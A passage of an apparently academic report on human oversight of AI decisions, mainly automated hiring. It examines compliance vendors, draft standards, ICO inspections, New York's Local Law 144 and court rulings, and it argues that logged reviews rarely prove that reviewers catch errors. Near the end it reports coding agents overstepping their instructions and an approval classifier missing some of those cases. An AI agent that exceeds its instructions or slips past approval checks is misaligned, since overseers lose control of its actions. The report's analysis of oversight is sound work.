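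EPC Group, a consultancy that advises users of Microsoft products, reads the same article as a rule about individual decisions. *EU AI Act Enterprise Compliance* matches Article 14 to "workflow design with mandatory human-in-the-loop", with a checkpoint for high-risk decisions and documentation of the oversight mechanisms. This is stricter than the law, which requires such a check only for remote biometric identification. Under EPC Group's version, the manager would again have to go through 800 applications one by one. EPC Group does not explain what the manager should look at or for how long, so the click from the first example would meet the requirement.

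Toolkits for building AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, now supply this checkpoint as ready-made code. LangChain, one of the best known, lets a developer make an agent pause before a chosen action until a person approves, edits or rejects it. Editing lets the reviewer correct a small mistake without discarding the rest. A developer who stores these responses can easily calculate the override rate, though not the error detection rate.

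Modulos comes closer to checking the review itself. Its sample record includes an internal audit, signed on 30 June 2026, that rates "Human review of claim denials" as effective. On 21 September an automated test fails because three customers learned of a denial before a claims handler had reviewed it. The example promotes weekly testing, but it makes a fair case against relying on an annual audit, since the failure comes only 12 weeks after the "effective" rating. The test is also legally relevant, because under the ICO's draft a review that comes after the decision has taken effect is not meaningful involvement. But it checks only the order of events, so a handler who approved every denial after two seconds would pass.

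### Tracing automation bias

Article 14(4)(b) is harder to turn into a control than the override requirement because it concerns a state of mind. It requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act makes the provider responsible for enabling this awareness, although the deployer's workplace can cause much of the bias. For example, the company that sells a hiring tool doesn't decide how quickly a manager must review applications. They also question whether the law should require only awareness when it could regulate the bias directly.

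Small changes in wording affect what a company has to prove. VDE, the German electrical engineering association, lists "prevention of automation bias" among the aims of human oversight, which is more than the Act requires. Langer and colleagues wrote a sample checklist to show its weaknesses, and one item requires less than the Act. It says that the overseer "has been made aware" of the tendency to trust AI too much. The Act requires lasting awareness, but this item only requires that the overseer was made aware once, which a certificate from a half-hour course last spring would prove.

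Most of the vendors' documents discuss human oversight without naming automation bias, so the table lists the closest measure each vendor asks for. The table also includes Sprinto, another compliance automation firm, which tells customers what auditors look for under the management standard ISO/IEC 42001. The last column uses the three levels of proof: that a measure exists, that people use it, and that it catches errors.

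| Source | What it asks for | What serves as proof | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langer and colleagues' sample checklist | An overseer who has learned about overtrust | Training record | Exists |
| Microsoft | Improvement actions linked to the law's requirements | A policy, setting or other action with the status "passed" | Exists |
| Credo AI | Steps on a checklist | Completed steps | Exists |
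| Vanta | Policies, procedures and documented processes | Documents based on templates, and evidence from connected systems | Exists |
| Gibson, for Ardoq | An assessment of the whole AI system | Named approver, rationale, and pass or fail | Exists |
| Stolk and colleagues, for Deeploy and partners | AI training, and overseers equipped to give feedback or overrule decisions | Training records and documented overrides | Exists; used, if overrides are on record |
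| EPC Group | A human checkpoint in the workflow | Description of the checkpoint, and a log of approvals if the customer keeps one | Exists; used, if there is a log |
| Sprinto, on ISO/IEC 42001 audits | A person who can intervene, and signs that oversight takes place | Training, approvals, actions and records | Exists and used |
| Modulos | A human review that continues to work after the audit | Dated result of an automated test | Used |

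None of the items reaches the third level. The list is short, and a vendor's paid templates may contain tougher questions than its public pages, but the pattern matches what Edelman's theory predicts. Competing companies in several countries have settled on a policy, a named person, a training record and an approval.

Stolk and colleagues provide a partial exception. They list signs that a customer's human oversight is working, and the first is that people "catch AI problems before customers do", which is nearly the error detection rate. But it appears above the controls as a sign of success, and none of the oversight controls includes measuring it.

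Existing software could probably track whether human reviewers catch errors. Modulos lets a customer send in figures from its own systems, such as a fairness measure for an insurance tool, and reopens a control if a test on those figures fails. An employer could presumably add applications with obvious scoring mistakes to the manager's queue and send Modulos the share the manager catches. The vendor would need to add a test with a minimum rate, and the customer would need a reason to ask for one. The worked example in the theory section suggests why few customers would ask while inspectors read only the paperwork.

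### One control for several laws

Vendors save customers a lot of work by letting one control count under several laws. Modulos says a control implemented once "counts everywhere it applies". Vanta lets customers reuse evidence across frameworks, and Microsoft says one improvement action can meet several requirements. EPC Group tells customers that most controls cover both the AI Act and NIST's framework.

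Using one control for several laws makes sense for something like encryption, which does much the same job whatever law requires it. It can mislead for human oversight, because monitoring a hiring tool as a whole may satisfy Article 14 but not UK law. If the software has a single "human oversight" control, naming one person to monitor the tool could mark both requirements as met.

Ardoq's method shows how the mistake could happen. Gibson recommends linking each requirement of the AI Act to a control in a framework the company already follows, such as NIST's. The company can then report that it complies with the Act because it has that control in place. The report is only as reliable as the link, which someone may have made quickly and nobody may have reviewed since.

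ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard for managing AI published in 2023, is a test case for this kind of borrowing. A company that passes an audit gets a certificate valid for three years. Vanta estimates that the standard overlaps with 40 to 50 per cent of the AI Act's high-level requirements. In the human oversight row of its comparison, Vanta pairs the Act's requirement for oversight measures that match the risk with the standard's requirement for detailed documentation to make oversight easier. Documentation is different from oversight, though it may well make oversight easier. Vanta does tell customers that a certificate doesn't guarantee compliance with the Act.

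The European Commission considered whether the standard could satisfy Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have a quality management system, and decided that it could not. It found that the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in the purpose of their management systems. ISO/IEC describes the standard as helping an organisation use AI responsibly "in pursuing its objectives", whereas the Act addresses risks to other people's health, safety and rights. Human oversight falls under a different article, so the decision does not settle any questions about reviewers. But it is evidence that officials do not automatically defer to vendors, who were already selling the standard as groundwork for the Act.

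Some of the vendors' readings are wrong. Vanta and EPC Group both tell customers that high-risk systems need an assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation officially approved to check products. Stolk and colleagues explain that most high-risk systems, including hiring tools, need only an internal assessment by the provider. EPC Group also wrongly places the monitoring of products after sale under Article 17, and it tells readers to act before August 2026, though the same page gives December 2027 as the start of the high-risk duties. These may be innocent mistakes, but EPC Group sells help with preparing for notified bodies, and a customer who believes the law requires one is more likely to buy it. Edelman argued that the law sounds more frightening when advisers describe it.

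Vanta is more careful in its newer *EU AI Act Checklist*, which it updated after the EU postponed the high-risk duties. Vanta warns customers not to treat compliance as "a single, universal checklist", because the duties depend on the company's role and on the AI system.

### What buyers are told to compare

A buyer who cannot judge oversight software may turn to a research firm. Gartner's *Critical Capabilities for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) compares 13 vendors, among them Credo AI, OneTrust, IBM, SAP and ServiceNow, on 13 capabilities. Several concern record-keeping: whether the product can find and list a company's AI systems, gather evidence, preserve an audit trail, and show how staff use AI and which data it draws on. Others cover how well the product handles compliance risk, enforces policies, updates its risk scores and routes requests for approval. The remaining four are whether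 it works with other software, suits people without technical training, is easy to install and tracks the value the company gets from AI.

Gartner's list does not include human oversight. The closest item is "Workflow and approvals", which, judging by its name, covers sending a request to the right person and recording the answer. Gartner's detailed scoring may cover more than the headings do. The omission also partly reflects the products' purpose, which is to keep track of all a company's AI systems rather than to display the applications a manager reads. Companies still buy them partly to show that they comply with Article 14.

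"Ease of implementation" could work against good oversight. A review step that makes the manager read the application before seeing the score takes longer to set up than a button and annoys more people. If two products differ only in this step, the one with weaker oversight will rate higher on this measure, and nothing on the list would obviously earn the stronger one credit for the errors it catches.

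### The vendors' case

Vendors argue that nobody can oversee an AI system without knowing that it exists. Stolk and colleagues describe an executive whose HR team has bought a CV screening tool and whose developers use an AI coding assistant, but who has no idea what these systems do. In Modulos' sample record, a search turns up an AI agent that a team leader built and never registered. No reviewer would have been watching that agent, so oversight has to start with an inventory of AI systems.

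Assigned roles and logs are also necessary. If nobody owns the hiring tool, a manager who notices strange scores has no one to tell. Without a log, the company cannot tell what the manager saw or whether the manager changed anything, and it cannot calculate an error detection rate. Microsoft adds that a company is better off finding gaps during planned work than during an audit or after an incident.

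Modulos tells companies that they need its product because "someone will ask for the record". It names a regulator, an auditor, a customer carrying out checks, and the company's own board, but not a rejected job candidate. This is a strong argument for keeping records, though it doesn't show that the records lead to better review.

The order in which companies do the work also matters. Stolk and colleagues advise beginners to spend the first six weeks listing their AI systems, appointing an owner, classifying the risks and drafting a policy on AI use. Procedures for human oversight come at the second stage. They estimate that the first year costs €30,000 to €50,000 for a company with fewer than 50 staff, and €500,000 to €1.2 million for one with more than 500. They advise companies to add more structure once they have a high-risk system, but a small employer that spends its budget on the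 first stage will have an inventory and a policy without any change in how the manager reviews scores.

Stolk and colleagues cite Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automated the pursuit of welfare debts, as a case where extensive compliance documents hid the lack of real oversight. They also warn that merely documenting AI systems in OneTrust or ServiceNow "creates false confidence". Deeploy competes with both companies, so it has an interest in saying this, but the criticism applies to the whole market. Stolk and colleagues' own sales case rests mostly on other benefits. They claim that companies with effective governance grow two to three times faster, citing the general topic page of a Harvard research centre. Their other headline figures cover failed projects and repairs after launch, and none of them measures wrong decisions about people.

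### The draft European standard

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are developing a standard on human oversight at the European Commission's request. It could carry far more weight than any vendor's document. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the German edition of the draft, prEN 18229-3, which deals only with human oversight. An earlier draft also covered logging and transparency. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, still referred to that combined draft in December 2025, when it issued its own guideline for use until the standards were ready. The first part of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* now covers only logging.

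DIN published the human oversight draft on 7 August 2026, and the German comment period ended on 7 October. The document is still a draft and has no legal effect. If the Commission approves the final version and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, providers who follow it will gain a presumption of conformity. Regulators must then assume that a system meets the parts of the law the standard covers, unless they can show what is wrong. Using a vendor's control does not give a provider this presumption, however many customers use it.

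The contents list covers several matters that the vendors' documents leave out:

- It has a heading on "reaction timeframe", which presumably concerns how quickly a person must be able to step in, and another for cases where people cannot intervene in real time.
- "Overload and conflict" has its own heading. None of the vendors in the table asks how many cases a reviewer handles.
- It divides oversight into three categories: reviewing outputs afterwards, intervening when an alert sounds, and monitoring continuously.
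- It treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as separate functions, where a product might offer one button.
- It lists "Awareness of automation bias" and "Testing for automation bias" separately.

The heading on testing is the most promising, because it goes beyond the awareness that Article 14 requires. A good test would give reviewers some wrong outputs and count how many they accepted, rather than ask them to define automation bias. The requirement must be short, because both headings on automation bias and the start of the next topic fall on the same page. The rules for checking biometric matches run to about three pages and include ways to keep reviewers independent of one another. This difference follows the Act, which gives specific rules for biometrics but is vague about nearly everything else.

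The standard is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, according to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British comment page for the draft. The maker of a hiring tool might test its screen on 30 volunteers in a quiet room and find that they catch most of the errors. A manager at the employer, with 800 applications and a deadline, could catch far fewer. Laux and Ruschemeier's objection to the Act would then apply to the standard as well.

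The Commission's own rules may make this hard to fix. Under its checklist for draft standards, tests should be reproducible and suitable for showing compliance objectively, which favours a real test over a training certificate. Requirements should also concern the product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. A minimum success rate for a review screen seems to meet both criteria. A limit on how many applications an employer may give one manager probably does not, although the standard could require the provider to state a safe workload in its instructions. The Commission also left Article 26, which sets the deployer's duties, out of its request for standards.

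A second document, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), could reach employers more directly. Known as ISO/IEC 42105, it is a draft international standard on the human control and monitoring of AI, and it covers organisations of all types. It was open for comment from November 2025 to 16 February 2026. Because it offers guidance, following it would not give a company a presumption of conformity under the AI Act. Vendors may still use it, since many of their products already build on ISO/IEC 42001.

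### Who writes the standard

CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. For *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, searched social media and public documents and found 143 people who said they took part. It counted 54 from companies and 24 from consultancies, together 55 per cent of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks and 13 from civil society. The consultancies Deloitte and Ernst & Young each had several people there, and consultants do not have to declare publicly which clients they represent.

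The Commission describes the committee's membership differently. A March 2025 questionnaire from the committee's own inclusiveness group found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the experts. Both counts could be biased. Consultants have a commercial reason to advertise their committee work online, which would raise their share in the first count, and people who care about inclusiveness may have been more likely to answer the questionnaire. The committee publishes no list of members with their employers, so outsiders cannot check either count.

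The number of participants may not be the best measure of influence. A company with offices in several countries can join several national delegations. One participant told Corporate Europe Observatory about people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same manager. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, said drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions. Companies can offer their existing internal policies, and the closer the standard is to a company's policy, the less that company has to change.

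This is a faster form of legal endogeneity. Employers' practices took decades to win acceptance in court in Edelman's cases, whereas a company's practice could enter a standard within a few years and gain legal force on the day the Commission cites the standard. Sebastian Hallensleben, the committee's chair at the time, acknowledged the related problem that standards tend to describe a process, which makes it harder to enforce an outcome.

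There are checks on this. Commission officials attend the meetings, and in February 2025 they reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. The European Parliament and national governments can object to a standard after the Commission cites it. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the inclusiveness group. The EU helps fund both organisations' standards work. Anyone in a member country can also comment on a draft during its public enquiry without belonging to a standards body, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). BSI's page for the human oversight draft shows four comments.

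Outsiders find it much harder to follow what happens before a draft comes out. Confidentiality rules cover all projects while they are under way, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 10* (2025). In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that the Commission was not ensuring an open and balanced process. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of meetings. The Commission replied that it had no record of the affiliations, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that important questions about transparency remained. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed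 the case on 25 November and found no maladministration, but that finding does not show who proposed which sentence of the human oversight draft.

The committee still has to deal with the comments and agree a final text before the Commission can assess it. CEN and CENELEC are also preparing a report on how the standards fit together, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026). Modulos, one of the vendors waiting for the result, promises to update its templates as the standards arrive. Many customers will therefore encounter whatever "testing for automation bias" comes to mean as a control, a task and a request for evidence. A required error detection rate would still be fairly useful in that form, because an inspector could check the number by repeating the test. If the standard only required employers to "consider" automation bias, the hiring manager's employer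 would upload another document as evidence.

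## Inspections and court records: how human review works in use

A vendor's help page cannot show whether a hiring manager opened an application before clicking "reject". Regulators and courts can find out more, because they can ask for a demonstration, read internal documents and make a company back up its claims. Their findings show how human review fails and what officials accept as proof of review. They do not show how often it fails, because regulators look where they expect to find a problem and people sue when they think something has gone wrong.

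### What 37 employers told the ICO

The most useful inspection of hiring so far is the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published on 31 March 2026. It covered 37 employers (*Introduction*). The ICO held video meetings with 16 of them and emailed the other 21. It found them through web searches and customer case studies on more than ten vendors' websites, then checked their privacy notices and careers pages for signs of automated decisions and picked a mix of sectors, tools and hiring stages. The sample therefore leaned towards employers likely to have problems with automated decisions, though it also included customers that vendors had chosen to showcase.

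The ICO asked how far people were really involved in decisions, what employers told candidates, which safeguards they had, and whether they used sensitive data. Some employers demonstrated their software, and the ICO also received risk assessments and records of how employers used personal data. Taking part was voluntary, and the ICO says the exercise was not an audit or an investigation. According to the chapter *Key findings*, the report names no employers or tools and does not cover outcomes, so the ICO cannot say how many good candidates lost out or what share of the tools' errors the managers caught.

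Most of the employers thought the rules on automated decisions probably did not apply to them. The ICO concluded that 16 of the 37 employers, or 43 per cent, were probably making solely automated decisions about candidates. It saw no clear evidence of this at the other 21, but that does not show that people there were really reviewing the decisions. Some employers had stopped using automated recruitment by the time the ICO contacted them, so the share among those still using it may have been higher.

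### A dashboard and a click

Employers generally defended their process by saying that they required hiring managers to look at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and to select candidates for the next stage by hand. In the chapter *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO does not accept this as sufficient proof. Employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to read the answers, or even the scores, of candidates ranked near the bottom.

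The ICO gives the example of a tool that marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can open every candidate's answers, and the training says to review all the scores. In practice the manager starts with the greens, may look at some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of red candidates as solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked the button each time.

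This employer would do well on most of the vendors' checklists. It has a named reviewer, a training record, full access to the data and a button that can change the result, and a log would show a human action for every candidate. A log that also recorded whether the manager had opened each red candidate's answers would have exposed the problem, and a vendor could easily supply one.

The case also shows why an average can hide a failure. Suppose the tool marks 100 of 800 candidates green, 200 amber and 500 red. It wrongly marks 10 weak candidates green and 30 strong ones red, and makes no mistakes with the ambers. A manager who studies the greens closely might remove all 10 weak candidates. Changing a tenth of the green results looks diligent, but the overall error detection rate is only 25 per cent. The employer avoids interviewing any weak candidates, but all 30 strong candidates marked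 red are still rejected.

The ICO also describes a better process, which it accepts as meaningful human involvement. A recruiter reviews every candidate's score, profile and interview answers, considers the tool's recommendation alongside other material such as CVs, and then decides whether to progress or reject each person. The software could be the same in both cases. A vendor can make the better process possible, but it cannot promise a customer that its product provides meaningful human involvement, because that depends on what the recruiter does with the lowest-scoring candidates.

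It is hard to say how much of the failure comes from the software. The vendor designed the red and green sorting, which encourages managers to skip the applicants marked red. The employer is responsible for the number of applications, the time allowed for reading them, and the failure to enforce training. In one of the ICO's examples, a company gets about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. At five minutes each, reading them all would take one person 833 hours, or nearly five months of full-time work, and no screen design would make that manageable for a single manager with a deadline.

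### Setting the weights beforehand

Before anyone applies for a job through an automated hiring tool, recruiters choose how much a quality such as adaptability should count, and psychologists or technical specialists help build the model that produces the score. The ICO accepts that these people take part but says that this is not enough, because they finish their work long before the tool assesses a particular applicant and cannot change the result. A company could argue that their judgment is present in every result, but someone who decided in January that adaptability should count for 30 per cent cannot notice in June that the tool has misread an applicant's career break.

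The ICO is more relaxed about what recruiters call "kill questions", yes-or-no questions that automatically remove people the employer cannot hire, such as those without the right to work in the UK. In the ICO's view the result is not a "decision", because the software only applies a fixed rule and does not evaluate the candidate. That makes sense for the right to work, but the ICO also includes questions about skills and qualifications the employer requires. An employer that replaced its scoring of experience with the question "Do you have five years' experience?" might therefore take the rejection outside the rules without assessing candidates any more fairly.

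### What the ICO asked of vendors

The ICO told developers of hiring tools to review their design and marketing in light of its findings, and suggested that they might need to write new guidance for customers. The request goes back to earlier audits of developers and providers of recruitment tools, which the ICO carried out with their consent between August 2023 and May 2024. The audits covered tools for finding, screening and selecting candidates but excluded generative AI and tools that process biometric data, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO Audit on AI Recruitment Tools*. The auditors made 296 recommendations and issued 42 advisory notes, and found problems such as a lack of accuracy testing and the collection of unnecessary personal data, according to the law firm Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Audit of AI Recruitment Tools*. In November 2024 the ICO announced that the companies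 had accepted every recommendation at least in part.

The 2024 audits found that employers could use a suitability score to make decisions, although many providers did not design or market their tools for that purpose. The ICO's later conversations with employers suggested that they were using scores this way. A vendor's "decision support" label describes how it expects customers to use the score, but it does not stop a busy manager from rejecting everyone marked red. Inspectors who examine only vendors can therefore miss how employers use the score, and those who examine only employers can miss that many of them use the same screen.

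It would be unfair to conclude that the 2024 audits failed, since they covered many other subjects and the employers in the 2026 report may have used different vendors' tools. Vendors also cannot add staff to a customer's HR department, but they can stop describing a dashboard as human review and show reviewers the evidence before the colour.

### What followed for the employers

All 16 employers agreed to act on the ICO's recommendations, and the ICO asked them for more information to demonstrate this. Edelman's theory predicts that officials will come to accept a common practice as compliance, but here the regulator refused to accept one. The loose word "meaningful" helped, because the ICO could ask what managers did with low-scoring candidates instead of whether a manager existed. This supports Bamberger and Mulligan's more hopeful view of open-ended law, at least for interpretation. Enforcement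 may be different, because the ICO could accept a new policy and a new training record as proof that the employers had changed their practice.

Employers can either introduce meaningful review of every candidate at every stage, or admit that the decisions are automated and provide the legal safeguards. The law firm DLA Piper calls meaningful review "a high bar" for employers with many applications and expects many of them to choose the safeguards. A strict reading of "meaningful" could therefore reduce the number of people reviewing applications instead of making their review more careful.

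That might still be an improvement for candidates, if they know they can ask for a human review. An honest label lets them ask, and reviewing 20 disputed rejections properly may help more than glancing at 500. The ICO found that most of the privacy information it read was too vague to tell people much about automated decisions, although many employers already had ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision.

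DLA Piper also notes that the ICO's guidance gives little detail on how to handle candidates' objections. The firm offers to help clients develop a process, much as advisers did in Edelman's account of discrimination law.

### Why surveys of checking prove little

Outside recruitment, most of the evidence comes from what companies say about themselves. The ICO's 2026 impact assessment cites government research in which 84 per cent of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs. In the same research, 67 per cent reported significant checking and 2 per cent reported no oversight. In a separate government survey, 1 per cent of UK businesses that handle digital personal data said they used automated decision-making in 2024, compared with 10 per cent of the largest.

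Those figures are less reassuring when compared with *Recruitment rewired*, in which most employers also believed that people made the decisions. The hiring manager in the red, amber and green case could honestly report "significant checking" after spending a whole day on the green candidates. The figures do not show what share of outputs a company checks, what the checker looks at, or how many errors the checker finds. They also cover AI of every kind, so an employee who corrects an AI-written email may count the same as one who reviews a rejected loan. The person who answers a survey for a large company may never have used the review screen.

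The ICO's impact assessment reports that many organisations call their systems "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics", and infers that automated decisions are rare because people remain involved. But the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, from the same month, describes employers using such a label for decisions in which nobody was meaningfully involved. *Recruitment rewired* examines fewer companies more closely, and it gives a good reason to distrust the 1 per cent figure.

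The ICO cites a survey in which 37 per cent of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely. The survey was run by Zinc, a background-checking company that sells to this market, and it polled individuals rather than companies, so its result is hard to compare with the government's. But people have less reason to exaggerate a practice that might get their employer into trouble.

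### New York's Local Law 144

The rules are easier to avoid in New York City than in the UK. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. An employer using one must get an independent audit each year for bias by sex and race, publish a summary, and notify candidates. The law sets no standard for human review, but it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Whether an employer has to meet these requirements therefore depends on the human's role in the decision.

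According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules limit the phrase to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including human judgment. An employer that gives the score 40 per cent of the weight, and the CV and cover letter 30 per cent each, is covered. If it cuts the score to 33 per cent and raises the CV to 34, it can say that it isn't, even if the software and the managers stay the same. Nobody has to show that the managers follow the percentages. Industry lobbying helped shape this definition, according to research summarised in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025).

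For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues studied compliance a few months after the law took effect. They trained 155 Cornell University students to search employers' websites and job listings as an applicant would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Among 391 employers, the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

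The missing reports do not prove that anyone broke the law. An employer might use no such tool, might have decided that its tool fell outside the definition, or might have sent the notice only to applicants. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the employer complied, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance." Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer saying that, in its opinion, the law did not cover its tool. Others told applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools, but that alone does not exempt them from the law.

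The study's sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouse or restaurant jobs. The students also did not submit applications, and no one can tell how many of the 23 employers were right. But the numbers stayed low. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports containing 116 audits after hundreds of hours of searching, and these covered about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. Some employers had posted a new audit at the old web address, so the previous one disappeared.

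The audits that did appear may not be typical either. Wright and colleagues looked at 386 impact ratios, which compare how often a tool favours one group with the rate for the group it favours most. Only nine were below 0.8, the level below which American regulators usually start to suspect discrimination. Auditors interviewed for a companion study believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers had a reason not to publish bad results, which could help someone sue them.

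### What the city's own inspections missed

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement and called it "ineffective" in December 2025. The responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline, 75 per cent never reached the department, and one caller was advised to complain to the employer.

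These figures are weaker evidence about human review than they seem. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, who write for a firm that performs bias audits, reports that the 17 problems concerned the audits' quality and independence, their data and methods, and their publication. The 32 companies the city checked came from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of employers with published audits. Employers that had excused themselves by pointing to a manager's discretion were therefore not on the lists, and nobody in either review asked whether their managers used that discretion.

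Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the department could do so but rarely did. The department blamed a lack of resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it could easily have missed such evidence because most complaints never reach it. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to use interviews and demonstrations of hiring tools, which could reveal how much weight a score carries in practice, but it declined to create a process for finding violations that no one had complained about.

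The department has since become more ambitious. Sam Levine, previously head of consumer protection at the FTC, took over as commissioner in early 2026, and the mayor has given the department more money, more staff and a research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November note to clients, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The main test will be whether the department questions employers that have decided the law does not apply to them.

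New York's problem has little to do with how vendors design their software. The definition allows two employers with identical software to reach opposite answers, and the city seldom checked those answers. A vendor might encourage employers to describe the score as one factor among several, but employers choose the weights and decide what to disclose.

### Courts that looked behind the reviewer

In SCHUFA (C-634/21), the EU Court of Justice treated a credit score itself as the decision, rejecting the credit bureau's argument that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. A German bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the bureau. The German court that referred the case had observed that a poor score led to refusal of a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice reasoned that treating the score as mere preparation would leave a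 gap in the applicant's protection, because the bank could not explain the score and the bureau would have no duty to.

The judges relied on how closely the outcome followed the score, and did not need to know how long a bank employee had looked at the file. An inspector could measure the same thing in a company's records. If a manager rejects 499 of 500 red candidates, the employer should explain why. The figure is not conclusive, but an inspector can use it to decide where to look. In SCHUFA, the bureau designed the score and the bank made it decisive by relying on it, yet the ruling can place duties on the bureau. This matters to any vendor that says its customers make all the decisions.

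The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined reviewers more directly in April 2023. Several drivers had lost access to Uber's app after its systems flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber said that specialists in its risk team had investigated, and that two of them had to agree before it permanently deactivated an account. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court did not. Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the staff had, and nobody had discussed the accusations with the drivers in person. The judges concluded that the human involvement was not much more than a symbolic act.

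On paper, Uber's process was stricter than Article 14 of the AI Act requires for hiring, because it had two reviewers for each case. The first court accepted that procedure as evidence of review, but the appeal court asked what the people involved had actually done. The failings it identified were in management. Uber built its own software, so there was no outside vendor to share the blame, and the ruling does not establish whether the fraud flag influenced the staff.

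Later cases have made it easier to ask such questions. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled in the case of an Austrian customer. A mobile phone company had refused her a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If a company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the applicant's interest in an explanation. An applicant who learns what a score was based on can better judge whether a reviewer added anything to it.

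In the United States, Derek Mobley is suing Workday, a maker of HR software, after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that he says used its tools. Workday argued that its customers made the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the central discrimination claims to proceed, partly because Mobley described a rejection that arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. In May 2025 the judge let the age discrimination claim go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40. These early rulings on allegations did not establish that Workday's software discriminated or that no person had reviewed Mobley's applications. But the time of the rejection, which hiring systems routinely record, made human review less plausible.

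### Approving an AI agent's requests

Hiring managers rarely leave usable public data on how often they agree with a tool. The use of AI coding agents does produce such data, because many agents ask for approval before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its own agent approved 93 per cent of these requests, and warned of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

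The 93 per cent figure is an approval rate, so, like an override rate, it does not show how many harmful requests users caught. Anthropic published something closer to an error detection rate for the AI classifier it built to take over many of the approvals. The classifier missed 17 per cent of a small set of real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. There was no matching figure for the human users, so these numbers do not show whether they or the classifier reviewed requests better.

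Here the vendor's design clearly creates part of the workload, since the vendor decides how often the agent requests approval. Anthropic had earlier found that confining the agent to a restricted area of the computer, where it could do less damage, cut these requests by 84 per cent in internal use. A hiring tool has no equivalent, because each rejection is a separate decision about a person.

Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with long experience did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping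 in. That may be sensible for code, which a programmer can test and often undo. For job applications, the ICO would not count this arrangement as review, and a rejected candidate cannot undo the decision. People who use coding agents also chose the tool and suffer from its mistakes, which gives them a reason to pay attention that a manager reviewing strangers' applications may not have.

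## Experiments: whether a recorded review catches errors

Experimenters can measure an error detection rate directly, because they plant the errors themselves or choose tasks with a known result. They can also give the same cases to one group with AI advice and to another without it, which an inspector reviewing last year's job applications cannot do.

### Two reviewers with the same log

Suppose a hiring tool makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, and 50 of them are wrong. Reviewer A overrides 50 decisions, of which 40 were wrong. Reviewer B overrides 50 at random and catches two or three errors on average, since one decision in 20 is wrong.

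| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B (average) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Decisions reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Errors caught | 40 of 50 | 2.5 of 50 |
| Error detection rate | 80% | 5% |
| Correct decisions spoiled | 10 of 950 | 47.5 of 950 |
| Wrong decisions left after review | 20 | 95 |

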